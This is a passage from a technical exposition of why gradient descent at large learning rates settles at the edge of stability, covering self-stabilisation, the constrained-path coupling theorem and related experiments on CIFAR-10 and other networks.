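When p is small, η̃ rises above the threshold and the oscillation grows. Once 4p² exceeds 2ηκ, the norm of the weights grows, η̃ falls back below the threshold, and the oscillation shrinks until the cycle starts again. Lyu and colleagues show that this cycle approximately conserves a form of energy, as a frictionless pendulum does, so they can replace p² with its average over a cycle.

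The oscillation also moves ω along the manifold by −p²∇log S(ω) per step. Write G for the length of ∇log S(ω). The spherical sharpness then falls by a fraction p²G² per step, and η̃ must rise at the same rate for the run to remain at the edge. Setting 2ηκ − 4p² equal to p²G² gives

p² = 2ηκ/(4 + G²)

and therefore a drift per step of

−2ηκ∇log S(ω)/(4 + G²)

This is the sharpness-reduction flow in their main theorem. It implies that the spherical sharpness falls by a fraction of at most 2ηκ per step, because weight decay cannot raise η̃ any faster. At their CIFAR-10 settings, halving the sharpness takes at least 6,900 steps.

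The theorem holds when ηκ is small enough and the run starts near a minimiser with η̃ near the threshold, under the same constant-rank and eigenvalue-gap assumptions as the earlier one. The starting direction needs a tiny random perturbation, because a run exactly at a minimiser would only shrink its weights. No later step needs added noise. Arora and colleagues' method cannot cover this case because it needs a manifold of minimisers and, as Ahn and colleagues had pointed out, a scale-invariant loss with weight decay has none. Lyu and colleagues also extended the proof to other methods that raise the learning rate when gradients are small and lower it when they are large, including a version of RMSprop with a single learning rate for all parameters.

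### Effects on the solution and on test accuracy

For linear regression with batch normalisation and more parameters than examples, Lyu and colleagues proved that the flow converges from any starting point to the linear model of smallest norm that fits the data. Gradient flow can converge to any model that fits the data, because weight decay on a scale-invariant loss changes only how fast gradient flow moves along its path on the sphere. In an experiment with 40 input features and 20 examples, the training loss fell to about 10^(−14) within 1,000 steps, and the test loss was 0.26. When the run entered the edge of stability, the training loss rose to around 10^(−4) and oscillated there, while the test loss fell to 0.16.

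A matrix completion experiment gave a larger improvement. The task was to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 800 of its 2,500 entries. The model had no explicit limit on rank and fitted the known entries early. At about step 2,000 the spherical sharpness began to drop, and the error over all entries fell from 1.12 to 0.013 as the recovered matrix came closer to rank 2.

They then trained image networks on the whole of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, far beyond the point at which the networks classified every training image correctly:

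| Network | Test accuracy when training accuracy reached 100% | Later test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, scale-invariant | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-20, scale-invariant | 60.8% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-20, standard | 67.5% | 80.4% |
| VGG-11 without normalisation | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In the first three networks, spherical sharpness fell over the long run as test accuracy rose. A scale-invariant VGG-11 without weight decay stayed at 66.4% test accuracy, and its spherical sharpness hardly changed after the first few steps. On a subset of 2,000 images, stronger weight decay lowered the sharpness faster, as the formula predicts. These comparisons are good evidence that the improvement requires both normalisation and weight decay, but weaker evidence that lower sharpness causes it, since sharpness and accuracy changed together.

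The theory also covers only part of what happened in the VGG-11 run. By about step 47,000, test accuracy had risen only from 69.1% to 72.0%. Most of the gain came after the training loss spiked near step 50,000 and recovered over several hundred steps. Lyu and colleagues do not explain such large spikes and note that they may not always reduce sharpness. The run also entered the edge of stability at the start of training, well before it was near any minimiser. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, 2/η̃ stayed below the spherical sharpness, whereas in the theory it oscillates around it. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to learning rates and weight decay too large for the theory, but smaller values would have made the experiments impractically slow.

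Lyu and colleagues attribute progressive sharpening in their setting to the shrinking of the weights, and there this follows directly from the equations. Shrinking weights cannot be the general cause, because networks also sharpen without weight decay or normalisation layers. Without weight decay, the length of scale-invariant weights cannot decrease, so any rise in their ordinary sharpness must come from a rise in the spherical sharpness, which this theory does not predict.

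## Self-stabilisation: how oscillation lowers sharpness

A run that jumps back and forth across a valley drifts towards its flatter end in the valley model, in the product of four scalars and under normalised descent, but each of those results relied on a special loss or a modified algorithm. In September 2022 Damian and colleagues derived the drift for ordinary gradient descent on a general smooth loss, by keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion than the quadratic model does. They combined it with a steady upward force on the sharpness, which the valley model lacked, and showed that the two hold the sharpness near 2/η. They call this feedback self-stabilisation.

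### The term that a quadratic model drops

Take a point θ* and move a distance x away from it along u. The gradient at the new point is

∇L(θ* + xu) = ∇L + xSu + ½x²∇³L(u, u) + smaller terms

where everything on the right takes its value at θ*. Here ∇³L(u, u) is a vector. Its component in any direction v is the third derivative of the loss, taken twice along u and once along v.

The first two terms are the gradient of a quadratic model. The second points along u and makes gradient descent oscillate. The third depends on the loss's third derivatives, which are zero for a quadratic because its Hessian is constant.

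The third term also has a simple meaning, because

∇S = ∇³L(u, u)

To prove this, write S = uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian. Let θ move at unit speed in some direction v, and let H′ and u′ be the rates at which H and u change. The product rule gives

S′ = uᵀH′u + 2u′ᵀHu

Since Hu = Su, the last term is 2S(u′·u). The vector u always has length 1, so u′ is perpendicular to u and this term is zero. The remaining term, uᵀH′u, is the third derivative taken twice along u and once along v. This holds for every v, which proves the formula. The proof requires S to be strictly larger than the second eigenvalue, the same gap that Arora and colleagues assumed.

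A gradient step from a point displaced by x therefore includes the extra movement

−½ηx²∇S

which is itself a gradient step on the sharpness, with learning rate ½ηx². The term xSu changes sign whenever x does, so it largely cancels over two steps. The extra movement depends on x², so jumps to either side push the parameters the same way, towards lower sharpness. There is an intuitive reason for this. At displacement x the oscillation adds about ½Sx² to the loss, and one way to reduce that amount is to reduce S. Gradient descent heads downhill in every direction at once, including that one.

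### Two coupled equations

Let θ* be a point where the sharpness is exactly 2/η and the gradient has no component along u. Damian and colleagues follow the run near θ* with two variables:

- x = u·(θ − θ*), the displacement along u
- y = ∇S·(θ − θ*), which is approximately the sharpness minus 2/η

Two constants, both computed at θ*, drive them:

- α = −∇L·∇S, the rate at which ordinary downhill movement raises the sharpness
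- β = ‖∇S‖², the strength with which oscillation lowers it

Progressive sharpening means that α is positive, which Damian and colleagues assume without explaining. In the simplest version of their theory, they also assume that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that the loss has zero curvature along both ∇L and ∇S.

Each step changes y by −η times the dot product of the gradient with ∇S. The constant part of the gradient contributes ηα to this change, and the part from the cubic term of the loss contributes −½ηβx². The linear part contributes nothing because the curvature along ∇S is zero.

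The update for x needs the same third derivatives in another role. If the run has also moved by some amount d perpendicular to u, the cubic part of the gradient has a component x(∇S·d) = xy along u. The linear part contributes (2/η)x. One step therefore takes x to x − η(2/η + y)x, exactly as it would on a parabola of curvature 2/η + y. Together:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

For some losses these equations are exact. One that Damian and colleagues give, with the variables renamed, is

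L(x, v, w) = ½(2/η + √β·v)x² − (α/√β)v − w

Here y = √β·v, and gradient descent on L reproduces both updates exactly. The third variable w increases by η at every step regardless of x and y, so its contribution to the loss falls steadily. A real network has many directions like w, along which training can continue while x and y regulate each other.

### The four stages

Each equation has one turning point. The oscillation grows when y is positive and shrinks when y is negative. The sharpness rises while |x| is below

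δ = √(2α/β)

and falls while |x| is above it. This divides a cycle into the four stages that Damian and colleagues describe:

1. Progressive sharpening. The sharpness is below 2/η and |x| is small, so the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Blow-up. The sharpness has passed 2/η, and |x| grows exponentially. It is still below δ, so the sharpness keeps rising.
3. Self-stabilisation. |x| exceeds δ, and the push from the oscillation outweighs progressive sharpening. The sharpness falls, although the oscillation is still growing.
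4. Return to stability. The sharpness is below 2/η again and |x| shrinks. Once |x| is below δ, the sharpness starts to rise and the cycle repeats.

The two equations balance only at y = 0 and |x| = δ. At this point, α and β affect the width of the oscillation but not the sharpness, which is 2/η for any positive α. This is how the theory explains why the sharpness stays near 2/η.

It also explains the experiment in which Cohen and colleagues lowered η from 2/200 to 2/300 midway through training. The change raised the threshold to 300 while the sharpness was still 200, so y became −100. The factor 1 + ηy fell to a third, and the oscillation should have died out within a few steps. With no oscillation to oppose α, the sharpness should then have risen to the new threshold, as it did.

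The catapult of Lewkowycz and colleagues fits the same equations with α = 0. In their two-vector model, close to zero loss, β = 4λ/n and x² = f²/λ, so the push ½ηβx² is 2ηf²/n. Their formula gives the same drop in curvature when ηλ is close to 2. For catapults to recur indefinitely, something would have to push the curvature back up, and a positive α does this.

Nothing in the derivation refers to neural networks. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, therefore regards self-stabilisation as a very generic behaviour of gradient descent, and progressive sharpening as the signature of deep learning. In this view, classical theory reverses cause and effect, because training succeeds when gradient descent itself keeps the curvature small. The claim that self-stabilisation is generic seems right for the downward push on sharpness, which only requires the sharpness to vary in some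 direction other than u. But a loss with α at or below zero would not stay at the edge.

### The cycle in continuous time

Per step, |x| changes by ηy|x| and y by η(α − ½βx²). If one step counts as η units of time, a smooth version of the dynamics is

X′ = XY

Y′ = α − ½βX²

where X stands for |x| and Y for y. Its fixed point is X = δ, Y = 0. Along any solution the quantity

E = (X/δ)² − ln (X/δ)² − 1 + Y²/α

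stays constant. To check, differentiate: the terms in X contribute 2Y(X²/δ² − 1), and the term in Y contributes 2Y(1 − X²/δ²). E is zero at the fixed point and positive everywhere else, and its level curves are closed loops around that point. A solution therefore travels round one loop for ever. Small loops take a time of 2π/√(2α), which is 2π/(η√(2α)) steps, and larger ones take longer.

Damian and colleagues compare the system to the Lotka–Volterra equations, the classic model of a predator and its prey. Sharpness plays the prey, which multiplies when left alone, and oscillation plays the predator, which thrives when there is plenty of prey and then eats it down. With N = e^Y for the prey and P = X² for the predator, the equations become

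N′ = N(α − ½βP)

P′ = 2P ln N

The first equation is the textbook one. The textbook version of the second uses a linear function of N instead of ln N, and the two functions are nearly equal when N is close to 1.

The conserved quantity E gives the size of a cycle. The sharpness peaks when X = δ, where E = Y²/α, so the peak excess over 2/η is √(αE). If the run crosses the threshold with a small displacement x₀, then E is about 2 ln(δ/x₀) − 1. Stronger progressive sharpening therefore produces larger swings in sharpness. A smaller initial oscillation does too, because the sharpness climbs for longer before the oscillation is large enough to stop it, but this dependence is only logarithmic. β hardly affects the height of the swings and mainly sets the scale of x.

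The average push does not depend on the size of the cycle. Y returns to its starting value after each loop, so its average rate of change is zero, and the average of X² must be 2α/β = δ². The companion site to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* derives the same value another way, by solving for the variance of the oscillation that keeps the sharpness constant.

### One cycle in numbers

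Let η = 0.02, so that the threshold is 100, and take α = 25 and β = 500,000. Then δ = 0.01. Progressive sharpening adds 0.5 to the sharpness per step, and the oscillation subtracts 5,000x². A run that starts at x = 0.001 and y = 0 goes as follows:

| Step | \|x\| | Sharpness | Extra loss, x²/η | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 100.0 | 0.000 | start |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 104.9 | 0.000 | blow-up |
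| 20 | 0.0058 | 109.5 | 0.002 | blow-up |
| 24 | 0.0119 | 110.3 | 0.007 | self-stabilisation |
| 28 | 0.0240 | 107.0 | 0.029 | self-stabilisation |
| 31 | 0.0306 | 97.4 | 0.047 | return to stability |
| 34 | 0.0198 | 86.8 | 0.020 | return to stability |
| 37 | 0.0072 | 84.8 | 0.003 | progressive sharpening |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 90.8 | 0.000 | progressive sharpening |
| 69 | 0.00002 | 100.3 | 0.000 | blow-up |

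For twenty steps the loss shows almost no sign of instability, although the sharpness is well above the threshold. The loss then spikes for about ten steps, peaking just as the sharpness drops back below 100. Cohen and colleagues saw the same order of events in their network. The mean of x² over the 69 steps is 0.000099, compared with a δ² of 0.0001.

The continuous version starts with E = 3.615 and predicts a peak sharpness near 109.5, a low near 90.5 and a peak |x| near 0.0255. The actual steps go further than predicted on all three, reaching 110.3, 84.8 and 0.0306. They also don't form a closed loop. The run returns to the threshold with a displacement about 40 times smaller than the one it started with, so the next cycle is larger, with a peak sharpness of about 118.

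Plain gradient descent on the example loss produces cycles that slowly grow, because each step uses values of x and y that are slightly out of date. The continuous model cycles for ever at a constant size, because nothing in it changes E. If x is measured in units of δ and y in units of √α, the only constant left in the two equations is η√α, which acts as the step size of the cycle. It is 0.1 here, and as it shrinks, the steps approach the closed loops of the continuous model.

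### Why real runs settle

In Damian and colleagues' experiments on real networks, the run settled at |x| = δ and y = 0 after a few cycles.

Their full equations, which drop the assumption that ∇S points in a direction of zero curvature, follow these runs closely. In a real network, each step multiplies the displacement that the oscillation has produced by I − η∇²L. The full equations therefore replace the constant β with a separate coefficient for each pair of steps s and t, which measures how much a push at step s still affects the sharpness just after step t. Damian and colleagues observed that the resulting system converges to the fixed point, but did not prove it. It probably converges because, in directions of positive curvature, an old push affects the sharpness less than a recent one.

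The simplest case shows how this can act as friction. Add a term ½μv² to the example loss, so that the curvature along ∇S is μ instead of zero. The equation for the sharpness becomes

Y′ = α − μY − ½βX²

The fixed point has not moved, but E now changes at the rate −2μY²/α. It falls whenever the sharpness is away from 2/η, so the loops spiral inwards. With actual gradient steps, the cycle also tends to grow, and near the fixed point the friction overcomes this growth when μ exceeds 2ηα. In the worked example, this means a curvature above 1, which is a hundredth of the threshold. A network has many directions with at least that much curvature relative to the threshold, so ordinary curvature is plausibly enough to damp the cycle, provided that a large enough share of ∇S lies in those directions.

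*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) tested the mechanism with a continuous model that follows the oscillation's midpoint, direction and half-width. The equation for the half-width is X′ = XY. The midpoint follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the jump, which contains the push ½x²∇S and the full curvature of the loss. In a convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, the sharpness rose past the threshold and then swung above and below it by shrinking amounts, and the model did the same. Marion attributes the overshoot to the time the oscillation needs to grow after the sharpness has crossed 2/η.

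For this delay, the two-variable theory predicts that the peak depends on how large the oscillation is when the sharpness reaches the threshold, but that the final half-width does not. Marion's second experiment supports this. Marion trained a three-layer network on 400 images and varied a minimum half-width imposed on the model. Larger minimums reduced the overshoot and the loss spike, but the half-width always settled at the same level. Dividing each step into eight smaller ones removed the loss spikes while the sharpness stayed regulated, which agrees with the extra overshoot in the table above. The timing of the swings matched gradient descent best when the steps were undivided and the minimum was small.

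### The same push in the earlier accounts

The cubic term shows that several of the drifts derived earlier in 2022 are one effect. Suppose a run jumps symmetrically between +a and −a along u, with sharpness 2/η. Each step adds −½ηa²∇S. Since η = 2/S, and ∇S/S is the gradient of log S, the drift per step is

−a²∇log S

In the valley that Ma and colleagues study, the drift is −2y²∇log h. On the valley floor, S = h²f″(0), so the drift equals −y²∇log S, which is the common formula with a = y.

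Because the valley is subquadratic, the sharpness on its floor is above 2/η while the valley is too sharp, and only the average curvature over the jump equals 2/η. The cubic term alone then overstates the drift by a factor of ηS/2. In their example with η = 3 and a start at (1, 1), it predicts a movement of 0.029 along the valley in the first step, whereas the formula −a²∇log S gives 0.0198 and the actual step is 0.0202. The two predictions agree once the valley has flattened and the jumps are small.

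In the normalised gradient descent studied by Arora and colleagues, every step has length η, so a symmetric oscillation has a = η/2. The common formula then gives a drift of −(η²/4)∇log S, which matches their result. Asymmetric oscillations give the same drift. Suppose the two ends lie at distances Cη and (1 − C)η from the minimum. At the first end, the gradient has length CηS and the effective learning rate is 1/(CS), so the push is −½Cη²∇log S. The push at the other end is −½(1 − C)η²∇log S, so the average is −(η²/4)∇log S for any C. For gradient descent on √L, a² = η²S/8, and the formula again gives their drift.

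In these two cases the push has nothing to oppose it, so the sharpness only falls. Weight decay on a scale-invariant loss does supply an opposing force, and here the two-variable theory reproduces the result of Lyu and colleagues in full. Near a minimiser, weight decay of strength κ contributes a gradient κθ, and the sharpness is proportional to 1/‖θ‖², so its slope along θ is −2S/‖θ‖. This gives α = 2κS. Let G be the length of the gradient of log S on the unit sphere, as before. Then β = S²(4 + G²)/‖θ‖². With S = 2/η,

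δ²/‖θ‖² = 2ηκ/(4 + G²)

This is exactly the squared displacement p² that Lyu and colleagues derived by averaging over their cycles. Damian and colleagues had argued heuristically that the two mechanisms are the same.

### Why the mechanism vanishes in one dimension

The one-parameter losses from the earlier sections can hold a stable oscillation, but not by self-stabilisation. With one parameter, u is the only direction, so ∇S has no component perpendicular to u along which the push could move the run.

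The cubic term need not be zero, but its effect does not build up. Let c = ½ηf‴x² be the push per step. At the threshold, one step takes x to −x − c, and the next takes it to x + c − c = x. In a direction with zero curvature, the two pushes would add up to 2c. Here the reversal along u undoes each push one step later, leaving only a fixed shift of the midpoint by c/2.

When ηf″ = 2, this shift has size f‴a²/(2f″). The same displacement appears in Litman's expansion, where it produces the squared third derivative in Chen and Bruna's condition. Gan interprets that squared term as a precise measure of the more general effect that Damian and colleagues describe. But a shift of fixed size cannot offset sharpness that keeps rising.

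In a direction of intermediate curvature μ, where the sharpness has slope g, the push moves the midpoint until the restoring force balances it, at a distance of a²g/(2μ). As μ goes to zero, this distance grows without limit, as in the criterion of Mulayoff and Stich.

In a real network, ∇S usually has some component along u as well. Damian and colleagues prove that its effect on x cancels over pairs of steps, up to small errors. It still makes the sharpness slightly higher at one end of each jump than at the other, so they plot two-step averages.

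The one-dimensional models and self-stabilisation also disagree about what sets the width of the oscillation. In the one-dimensional models it depends on η and on the shape of the loss along u. According to Damian and colleagues it is δ whatever that shape, because only at |x| = δ does the push balance progressive sharpening. The shape along u then affects the final sharpness instead. If the loss along u falls below the parabola of curvature 2/η by ρx⁴/24, the sharpness at the two ends of the jump settles at

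2/η − ρδ²/3

and if the loss rises above the parabola by the same amount, it settles equally far above 2/η. This offers an explanation for the small excess over 2/η that Cohen and colleagues measured with cross-entropy.

Damian and colleagues found both shapes in their networks. The loss along u usually grew more slowly than the parabola when the run first became unstable, then gradually came to grow faster as training continued at the edge. Ma and colleagues had found only slower growth, in other networks, along the gradient direction and near the end of training. If the loss can grow faster than the parabola along u while the sharpness stays under control, then something other than flattening contains the oscillation in those runs.

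## The constrained path: theorem, tests and limits

The feedback between oscillation and sharpness involves only two directions of parameter space, and a network learns by moving in the others. Cohen and colleagues had already compared training at the edge to constrained optimisation, in which gradient descent lowers the loss while the step size stops the sharpness from rising. Damian and colleagues used this comparison to define a specific path and proved that gradient descent stays close to it, under certain assumptions and for a limited time.

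### The path without the oscillation

The constrained problem is to minimise L(θ) subject to S(θ) ≤ 2/η. Projected gradient descent on this problem gives the constrained trajectory θ†. Each update takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest point of a stable set, which contains the points whose sharpness is at most 2/η and whose gradient has no component along u. The second condition keeps the path on the valley floor, since otherwise it could become unstable.

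Suppose θ† has reached the threshold. A full gradient step would raise the sharpness by ηα, and the shortest way back is to move against ∇S. The combined update is approximately

θ† → θ† − η[∇L + (α/β)∇S]

Here ∇S means only the part of the sharpness gradient perpendicular to u, and β is its squared length. The bracket is the loss gradient with its component along ∇S removed, so the path moves downhill as far as it can without changing the sharpness.

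The oscillation in gradient descent produces the same average movement as the projection. Since x² averages δ² = 2α/β, the push of −½ηx²∇S averages −η(α/β)∇S. In the three-variable example loss of the previous section, the constrained path keeps x and v at zero and moves only along w.

### The coupling theorem

The theorem's accuracy depends on ε, the largest value of η√α along the path. This is the step size of the feedback cycle, equal to 0.1 in the worked example. The theorem gives three formulas:

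L(θ) = L(θ†) + x²/η, with an error of order εδ²/η

S(θ) = 2/η + y + (∇S·u)x, with an error of order ε²/η

θ = θ† + v, with an error of order εδ

In the second formula, ∇S is the full sharpness gradient. The vector v is the predicted displacement from the constrained path, x is its component along u, and y is the change in sharpness that its other components cause. Both x and y follow the fuller form of the feedback equations, whose coefficients change during training. The term (∇S·u)x is the slight difference in sharpness between the two ends of each jump.

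The swings in sharpness are of order √α, which equals ε/η. The sharpness error is of order ε²/η, or ε times the size of the swings. In the worked example, √α is 5 and ε²/η is 0.5.

The formulas hold for a number of steps of order 1/ε, or 1/(η√α). They also require the predicted |x| never to fall below a fixed fraction of δ, because when the oscillation is very small, a tiny error in x changes the timing and size of the next blow-up. In the worked example |x| drops to 0.002δ, so cycles that large meet this condition only if the fraction is very small.

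### What the theorem assumes

The assumptions concern the loss along the constrained path.

- **Progressive sharpening.** The coefficient α must be positive. The theorem also requires the angle between the downhill direction and ∇S to stay clearly below 90 degrees, and ∇S to be comparable in size to the largest third derivatives. Otherwise other cubic effects could swamp the stabilising push.
- **One unstable direction.** The second-largest Hessian eigenvalue must stay below c/η for some fixed c less than 2.
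- **Bounded fourth-order terms.** The third derivatives must change slowly enough for a cubic expansion to remain accurate across the oscillation. Formally, the fourth derivatives can be at most of order η times the square of the third.
- **Mild behaviour elsewhere.** Third derivatives that involve two directions perpendicular to u must be smaller than the largest by a factor of order ε. The displacement perpendicular to u must lie mostly in directions of low curvature, and any negative curvature must be small compared with the sharpness.

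Damian and colleagues plotted the relevant quantities along the constrained path in six settings. They used squared loss with a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet18 and a Transformer, and logistic loss with a convolutional network and a Transformer. To satisfy the assumption of one unstable direction, they ended each run when the second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η. The other assumptions mostly held, but the fourth-order bound often failed for ResNet18 and for logistic loss. Statements such as "of order ε" describe a limit, so plots at a few learning rates can support them but not prove them.

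### The experiments

The main tests used squared loss on three models. A three-layer fully connected network of width 200 and a three-layer convolutional network of width 32 both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. A two-layer Transformer learned to classify film-review sentences from the SST2 dataset as positive or negative.

For each model, Damian and colleagues ran gradient descent until it became unstable, then computed gradient descent, gradient flow, the constrained path and the predicted displacement side by side from that point. They switched to 64-bit arithmetic after the first instability because rounding errors matter while |x| is tiny. Each constrained step required calculating the top eigenvalue three times, so the path is a tool for analysis, not a way to train with less computation.

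The predicted curves for loss, sharpness and distance closely followed the measured ones. Gradient descent moved away from gradient flow at a steady rate, but its distance from the constrained path stayed bounded and settled at δ. Because δ is computed from derivatives of the loss rather than fitted to the distance curve, this agreement is strong evidence for the mechanism. However, the evidence covers only the period with one unstable direction, and the curves were compared only by eye, without an overall error figure.

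Logistic loss broke the first version of the equations, because the cubic expansion leaves out how the loss along u departs from a parabola. The generalised equations measure that departure directly:

F(x) = L(θ† + xu) − L(θ†) − x²/η

and change the update along u to

x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηF′(x)

The equation for y stays the same, so the oscillation still balances at |x| = δ. The sharpness now settles at 2/η − F′(δ)/δ + F″(δ), which gives the small offsets from the threshold described earlier. These equations tracked gradient descent in every setting Damian and colleagues tried, including logistic loss and cross-entropy. But using them requires the true loss along u as an input at each step, and the coupling theorem covers only the cubic version.

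### Falling loss, fast training and warm-up

The descent lemma fails for gradient descent at the edge but still holds for the constrained path. A constrained step has almost no component along u, so the curvature it meets is at most the second eigenvalue, c/η. Let P be the gradient with its components along u and ∇S removed. To leading order, each step lowers the loss by at least

½η(2 − c)‖P‖²

The loss of gradient descent is this falling curve plus a bounded term, x²/η, from the oscillation. The oscillation accounts for most of the change in loss over a few steps, but the steady fall dominates over many steps.

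The theorem covers too few steps to complete this argument. By the angle assumption, α² is comparable to β‖∇L‖², so the typical extra loss δ²/η is comparable to ‖∇L‖²/(ηα). The constrained loss falls by roughly η‖∇L‖² per step, so it takes about 1/(η²α) = 1/ε² steps to fall by as much as the extra loss. Over the 1/ε steps the theorem guarantees, it falls by only a fraction ε of the extra loss, which is the same order as the theorem's error. The long-run decrease therefore depends on gradient descent staying near the path for much longer than the proof covers, as it did in the experiments.

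The constrained path also explains why large learning rates train quickly. It gives up movement in only two directions and uses the full η in the rest. When Damian and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, large fixed learning rates converged much faster and gave better test accuracy than resetting η to 1/S at every step. Still, losing two directions out of millions can slow training if the gradient points partly along one of them. If the downhill direction is at 60 degrees to ∇S, the projection removes a quarter of the first-order progress.

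Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which often allows a larger final rate. Damian and colleagues suggest that each small increase puts the run slightly above the threshold, and self-stabilisation then lowers the sharpness before the next increase. With a sharpness of 200, raising η from 0.01 to 0.011 makes the oscillation grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, which leaves time for self-stabilisation to act. Raising it to 0.05 at once makes the oscillation grow ninefold per step, and the run may diverge before the sharpness falls. They offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it.

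### How far the guarantee reaches

A small feedback cycle lasts about 4.4/ε steps, so the theorem covers a fixed number of cycles that depends on its unspecified constants. The descent argument shows only that ‖P‖ becomes fairly small at some step within the time span, which does not prove convergence. Even if convergence were proved, the limit might be a point where the loss can be lowered only by raising the sharpness, since such a point solves the constrained problem.

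Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, reaches the longer time span by a different method. The loss is g + sh, where the minimisers of g form a valley, h drives slow movement along it, and s is small. As s goes to zero, gradient descent follows the gradient flow of h, constrained to the part of the valley with sharpness at most 2/η. The oscillation changes sign every step, the feedback cycle takes about 1/√s steps, and progress along the valley takes about 1/s steps. In this setting α is proportional to s, so ε is proportional to √s. The coupling theorem therefore covers the time of the feedback cycle, but the loss falls on the slower scale of 1/ε² steps.

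Berthier's derivation matches terms of equal size without bounding the error, so its result is a well-supported conjecture. It also assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable region, which can fail in artificial examples. On the loss ½yx² − sy, for example, a run with x exactly zero never oscillates, and its sharpness y rises past 2/η without limit. Berthier's main example includes a small slope along x that prevents this. The coupling theorem rules out the same problem by requiring the oscillation to stay above a fraction of δ.

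Kreisler and colleagues showed that the theorem also fails for products of scalars, because of the structure of the stable set. Near the minima of such a loss, the only direction that reduces the error is u, the direction that oscillates. The gradient therefore points along u, and its component along u is zero only where the loss is zero. In a product of three weights, the rest of the stable set consists of points where the product is ½ and the two smaller weights are equal. These points are separate from the minima, so no constrained path can take the loss smoothly to zero.

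A second input removes the obstacle in a model that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*. With weights a, b₁ and b₂, the loss is

½λ₁(ab₁)² + ½λ₂(ab₂ − 1)²

where λ₁ is the large variance of an irrelevant input and λ₂ the small variance of a useful one. When b₁ is zero, the gradient has no component along b₁, which is the sharp direction, with curvature λ₁a². The loss can then fall to zero as b₂ grows while a stays fixed, so the stable set contains a usable path.

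For this model, Liu and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to zero loss with a final sharpness of at most 2/η. They also proved that if training starts at a sufficiently flat point, the sharpness rises above 2.37/η and then falls back close to 2/η. The proof covers a specific set of starting points and limits the size of b₁ at every step. The broader upper bound on sharpness during training is 4.71/η, which is loose for a theory of sharpness near 2/η.

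*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* drops the condition on the gradient along u and derives almost the same path with a heuristic argument that averages over the oscillation. In a Vision Transformer trained with squared loss at η = 0.01, this path stayed close to gradient descent long after the sharpness had reached 2/η, while gradient flow moved steadily away. This evidence for long-run tracking is only experimental.

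Litman's objection also stands, since none of this explains how training reaches the edge. Damian and colleagues begin their analysis when the projected point first has sharpness 2/η.

### An intervention at the threshold

If oscillation adds a drift of −(α/β)∇S, a run that stops oscillating should lose that drift. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 512 units on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full-batch gradient descent, squared loss and η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the threshold of 200, they split the run into two branches. One kept η = 0.01 and stayed at the edge of stability. The other halved η, which raised its threshold to 400 and let it train stably until the sharpness reached that value. They compared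 the branches at equal values of learning rate times steps, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

The theory predicts the gap for any group of examples. Let ℓ be the group's average loss and τ the learning rate times the number of steps since the split. For small τ, the stable branch's loss minus the edge branch's loss should be about

(α/β)(∇ℓ·∇S)τ

A group gains from staying at the edge if lowering the sharpness also lowers its loss. Averaged over all training examples, ∇ℓ·∇S equals −α, which is negative. The edge branch should therefore fall behind on total loss at equal τ, and only some groups can gain.

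Kwag and colleagues followed four groups of 50 examples: inliers (typical images), boundary points (ambiguous images), output-outliers (typical images with the wrong label) and input-outliers (images they had shifted far away from the other class).

| Group | Squared cosine between group gradient and u | Branch where loss fell faster | Part of ∇ℓ·∇S from directions other than u, relative to the part from u |
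|---|---|---|---|
| Input-outliers | 0.68 | Edge | 1.05 |
| Output-outliers | 0.47 | Edge | 0.31 |
| Boundary points | 0.09 | Stable | 0.53 |
| Inliers | 0.02 | Stable | 3.54 |

The mixed result is consistent with the extra drift, and a difference in speed alone would not easily produce it. In one control, Kwag and colleagues shifted each input-outlier by the same distance in a random direction. The group's gradients then no longer lined up with u, and its advantage mostly disappeared. In another control, which used cross-entropy, the input-outliers still lined up with u, but their gradients shrank once the network had learned them, and only the wrongly labelled images gained.

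The design gives good causal evidence that staying at the edge changes which examples a network learns, but weaker evidence for the drift formula. Kwag and colleagues ranked the groups by the squared component of their gradient along u and compared this ranking with one based on ∇ℓ·∇S. The rankings had a correlation of 0.81 and the same leading group at 77% of checkpoints, against 25% by chance. However, only the part of ∇S perpendicular to u produces lasting movement. This part contributes less than a third as much as the part along u for the output-outliers, and about as much for the input-outliers (last column of the table). A direct test would compare the measured loss gaps with the perpendicular part alone.

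The effect also depends on the number of classes. At the split in the car and truck experiment, the three largest eigenvalues were 200.3, 99.7 and 46.0, so only one direction was near the threshold. On downsized ImageNet photographs, the input-outliers benefited from training at the edge of stability when there were two or three classes, but with five or ten classes every group did better on the stable branch. Kwag and colleagues attribute this to several sharp directions competing for the instability.

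## Self-stabilisation with several unstable directions and with mini-batches

Damian and colleagues proved their coupling theorem for full-batch training with one unstable direction. They left two cases for later work that together cover most real training: runs in which several eigenvalues reach 2/η, and runs that use mini-batches.

### What changes when eigenvalues tie

The sharpness is not differentiable where the two largest Hessian eigenvalues are equal. Restricted to its two sharpest directions, the Hessian is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix. If its diagonal entries are a + b and a − b and its off-diagonal entry is c, its eigenvalues are a ± √(b² + c²). As a function of b and c, the larger eigenvalue is a cone with its tip at b = c = 0, where the two eigenvalues are equal. The gradient ∇S does not exist at the tip, so the push −½ηx²∇S is undefined there.

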